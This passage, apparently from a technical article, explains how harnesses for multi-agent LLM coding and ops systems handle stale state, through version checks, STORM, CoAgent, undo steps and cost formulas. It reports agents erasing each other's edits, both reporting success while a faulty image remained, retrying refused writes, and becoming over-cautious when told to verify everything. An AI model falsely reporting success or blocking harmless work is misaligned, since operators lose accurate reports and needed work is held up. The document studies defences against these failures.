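The protections are partial and vary by tool. Gemini CLI can open an untrusted folder in a restricted mode that ignores the project's settings and stored memory. This mode is off by default and applies to a whole folder, so an outdated note in a trusted folder still enters the context. OpenClaw labels some incoming messages as untrusted and neutralises text that imitates a system message. Codex adds a project's instruction file to the context without a label showing how far to trust it.

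In the deployment example, an approval prompt would show the user a normal deployment command containing `orders-db-1`. The user would have reason to stop it only if they knew that the data had moved. The prompt controls the agent's action, but the harness hasn't checked the belief behind it.

The inspection covers versions from spring 2026 and describes code rather than behaviour. It leaves out Claude Code, whose source is not public. Claude Code's documented matching and read-before-edit rules, described earlier, check freshness for edits but not for commands.

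### Refusing a write when the file has changed

Databases have long used a stricter rule called optimistic concurrency control. Everyone works without waiting, and the system deals with a conflict only if one occurs. Suppose two agents edit `pricing.py`:

1. Agent A reads the file. The harness returns the text and records that A has seen version 7.
2. Agent B also reads version 7.
3. B adds a discount function. The file is still at version 7, so the harness saves the change as version 8.
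4. A submits its own edit, on the condition that the file is still at version 7.
5. The harness finds version 8, refuses the edit and sends A the current text.
6. A redoes its edit on that text, and the harness saves it as version 9.

Without the condition, A could have saved its old copy over B's and erased the discount function without triggering an error. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) reproduced this kind of loss in Letta, a system whose agents can share a block of memory. Four GPT-4o agents each had to read a shared plan and append a step. Over six rounds, 18 of the 24 additions disappeared.

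The comparison in step 5 and the save have to be a single operation, or another agent could change the file between them. The harness should also keep the version number itself instead of asking the model to supply it. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested both ways of supplying the number with small open models. In 43.7% of its proposals, Phi-4-mini gave a different number from the one it had been shown. Sometimes the wrong number matched the new version, and unsafe writes went through in 14.7% of Phi-4-mini's cases, compared with none when the harness kept the number.

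### When a different file has changed

A version check on the file being written can't catch a decision based on a different file. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case on a live cluster of servers, where a faulty update had put the wrong image (a packaged copy of a program) on several services. Agent A had to find and repair those services, while Agent B had to create a trial copy of one service using the same image as the original.

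B read the image before A repaired it, and A listed the services before B's trial copy existed. Both agents reported success, but the trial copy still had the bad image and would have received customer traffic at the next release. Checking each object's version would not have stopped either write, because the agents never wrote to the same object.

STORM, a system for teams of coding agents, covers this case for files. It remembers every file an agent has read and accepts a write only if

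$$v_g^{\text{seen}} = v_g^{\text{now}} \quad \text{for every file } g \text{ the agent has read.}$$

If the check fails, STORM returns the current text of the target file, a summary of what changed in it and a list of the other files that are out of date. It also briefly reserves the file for the agent whose edit it refused, so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's edits.

In *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested STORM on 16 Python projects with the working code removed. A manager agent divided the work among up to four other agents. The researchers compared STORM with a single agent and with a team whose members worked on separate copies of the project that the manager later merged. The table shows results for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

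| Arrangement | Tests passed, average per project | Tests passed, all projects together | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 66.4% | 20.7% | $66 |
| Team with separate copies | 63.8% | 24.6% | $212 |
| Team with STORM | 82.5% | 46.2% | $292 |

The version check explains only part of this gain. STORM's agents also wrote a short comment above each edit, giving their name and the purpose of the change. Without these comments, the average per project fell to 70.9%. A team whose agents were only told to stay out of one another's files scored 65.4%. The check may therefore account for about 5 points and the comments for about 12, although the setups also differed in other ways. With Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a single agent had a higher average per project than the STORM team, but the team passed more tests in total.

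STORM checks only edits made through its own file editor, so a shell command can change a file without being checked. It also rejects an edit when another agent has changed an unrelated function in the same file. An edit can also pass the check and still be wrong, for example when two agents make incompatible assumptions about code that neither has written yet.

An agent may also have seen too little of the environment, and a record of its reads does not help with this. *PatchOptic for Shared-State LLM Workflows with Projected Views and Verified Structured Updates* (2026) proposes giving the model a partial view and having a program check the model's suggested change against the whole state. The program can consider references and permissions that the model never saw.

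### Is it cheaper to wait, start again or repair?

Khan lists five ways in which agents that share an environment can go wrong even if each reasons correctly:

- Another agent changes a value while the model is still working from the old one.
- A tool disappears between the agent's decision to use it and the call.
- An agent builds on a result that another agent later withdraws.
- Several actions take effect in a different order from the one the agent intended.
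- Two agents read copies of the same data that disagree.

Khan gives computer-checked proofs that suitable rules prevent each of these, assuming among other things that the underlying locks work correctly. Khan also ran three small workflows with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to measure the cost of preventing the first. Refusing outdated writes increased token use by about 8% in one workflow and had no measurable cost in the others. Locking, which makes other agents wait, multiplied the cost of the busiest workflow by up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and 2.3 with Claude.

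These figures for refusal are too favourable. In one workflow, the harness discarded the reviewer's refused write in every session, so nobody paid to redo it. A separate test with GPT-4o mini did include repeated work. If $r$ is the rate of refusals, the extra tokens came to roughly

$$1.08\,r,$$

or about one repeated model response per refusal. At a refusal rate of 10%, that is 11% more tokens.

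Lyu and colleagues found much more overhead when a conflict forced an agent to restart its whole task. They built ten pairs of conflicting tasks and ran them with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Without coordination, only 13% of trials ended correctly. Restarting used 1.83 times as many tokens as running the two agents one after the other, and took longer. Locking saved almost no time, because the agents often blocked each other and one had to start again.

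The paper's own method, CoAgent, notifies an agent when something it has read changes, and lets the agent decide whether the change matters and what to repair. It was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one after the other and used 15% more tokens. In the trial copy case, agent B corrected the image with one command about 6 seconds after A's repair, while restarting B took about 29 seconds.

The agent can misjudge the notice, as it did in 5 of 100 trials. That error rate may be acceptable when a person reviews the result, but less so when the next action deletes something. A refusal suits dangerous actions better because it doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

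### Actions that cannot be undone

CoAgent also prepares for mistakes that it detects too late. Each tool that changes something has three parts. The first saves whatever is needed to undo the action, such as a copy of a database that is about to be deleted. The second carries out the action, and the third can reverse it. Some actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, can't be reversed, so CoAgent holds them back until every agent earlier in a fixed order has finished. The drawback is this delay, which affects only the irreversible actions.

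Safeguards also need to protect the order of actions. LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, has a standard component that runs all the tool calls in one model response at the same time. Khan gave it five calls that depended on one another, from creating a database to opening it to live traffic. With simulated delays, the call to open traffic finished before the database had been created.

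GPT-4o mini sent several calls together in all 30 runs, and in 22 of them the calls took effect in the wrong order. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent one call at a time and avoided the problem. The conversation record listed the results in the intended order even when the calls had taken effect in a different one, so a developer reading it would not have seen the error. Running the calls one after another removed the error in all 33 sets of calls that Khan tested, but lost the time saved by running them together.

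### Do checks make agents slow and over-cautious?

Checks can have this effect, as the instructions to verify everything did for Claude Opus 4.7 in *AGENTABSTAIN*. A check in the harness partly avoids this problem because it interrupts the agent only when something has changed. But most changes are harmless, and a crude check stops the agent for those too.

Zheng and colleagues measured how often this happens. In 16 operations, such as promoting a database snapshot to production, they changed something just before each write. Some changes, such as a failed validation of the snapshot, made the operation unsafe, while others, such as a new entry in its audit record, were harmless. The table shows results for 3,520 scripted operations per check, of which 1,600 involved a harmless change.

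| The write goes ahead if | Blocked, among harmless changes | Unsafe writes, all cases | Completed safely, all cases | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0% | 45.5% | 54.5% | 0.22 ms |
| Nothing in the environment has changed | 100% | 0% | 29.0% | 0.13 ms |
| The record's version is unchanged | 80% | 0% | 38.1% | 0.10 ms |
| The facts that make the action safe still hold | 0% | 0% | 74.4% | 0.19 ms |

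The checks themselves take almost no time. The drawback is needless refusals, all of which a check of the relevant facts avoided. The 80% figure reflects the design of the test, in which four out of five harmless changes altered the record itself. In a second test with randomly timed changes, the version check's needless refusals rose from 4.8% to 45.5% of attempts as harmless changes became more common.

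The precise check requires someone to write down every fact that matters. When Zheng and colleagues tested it on five dangers that their conditions left out, such as an expired approval, it missed all five. The version check caught the three that changed the record, but it missed a new reference to a file about to be deleted and a used-up quota, because these were stored in other tables.

Adding a condition about the other table did not fully solve this. When another program was adding a reference at the same moment, the deletion still went ahead in all 100 trials. The deletion was blocked only when both programs had to lock the same record first, which raised the typical time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds.

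Checking the relevant facts is probably enough for a routine update. Before a permanent deletion, a harness could also require that the version has not changed. This would cause more needless refusals, and Zheng and colleagues did not test the two checks together.

An agent may try again after a refusal. In trials where no retry was safe, four small open models retried in 48.2% of cases when the refusal notice contained only a version-change message and a possibly outdated copy of the record. Supplying the true current state lowered this rate to 26.6%. Adding that a required condition had failed lowered it to 5.2%, and naming the condition lowered it to 1.6%. The harness would have blocked these retries too, but each one uses a model call.

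### When is a check worth making?

Let $p$ be the chance that the evidence is wrong in a way that matters, $d$ the chance that the check reveals this, $L$ the loss the agent would then avoid, and $c$ the cost of the check. The check pays if

$$p \cdot d \cdot L > c.$$

Take an agent that is about to reword an error message, using text it read ten minutes ago. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the text has changed, rereading would reveal this 95% of the time, and a bad edit costs $0.50 to redo. The expected saving is

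$$0.02 \times 0.95 \times \$0.50 = \$0.0095.$$

If rereading costs $0.02, the agent should go ahead without it. The check would begin to pay at a risk of about 4%.

Now suppose the agent is about to delete `orders-db-1` for good, because a note says that no service uses it any more. With the same probabilities and a loss of $50,000, the expected saving is

$$0.02 \times 0.95 \times \$50{,}000 = \$950.$$

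Asking an engineer to confirm might cost $25, which would be worth it even if the chance of error were only 1 in 1,000.

Needless refusals belong in the calculation as well. If a check stops a sound action with probability $f$, and each such stop costs $D$, the condition becomes

$$p \cdot d \cdot L > c + (1-p)\,f\,D.$$

Even if the check stopped four out of five sound deletions and each delay cost $100, stopping them would add only about $78 to the average cost of checking a deletion. That is worth paying for a deletion, but the same check would add about $0.16 to a rewording that costs $0.50 to redo, even if each stop cost only $0.20.

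The value of $d$ is easy to overestimate. Reloading a page from the same outdated cache reveals nothing, so $d$ is zero and the check is worthless. Even a reversible action may have a large $L$ if nobody notices the mistake. For example, the trial copy with the bad image was easy to correct, but both agents had reported success.

A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to $p$. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, 87% of proposals had confidence in the top tenth of the scale, and confidence separated safe actions from unsafe ones little better than chance. This is unsurprising, because the model had no information about the change. The harness can estimate $p$ better from the observation's age and how often its source changes.

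How much a change matters also depends on the agent's job. Khan took decisions that agents had made after reading a value another agent hadn't yet filled in, and replayed them with the completed value. This changed the reviewer's decision in all 43 cases and the engineer's in 18 of 33, but it changed none of the editor's 100 decisions, because the editor was writing a definition that didn't depend on what it had read. A harness that made all three agents reread before every write would do as much checking for the editor as for the reviewer, but the editor's checks would bring no benefit.
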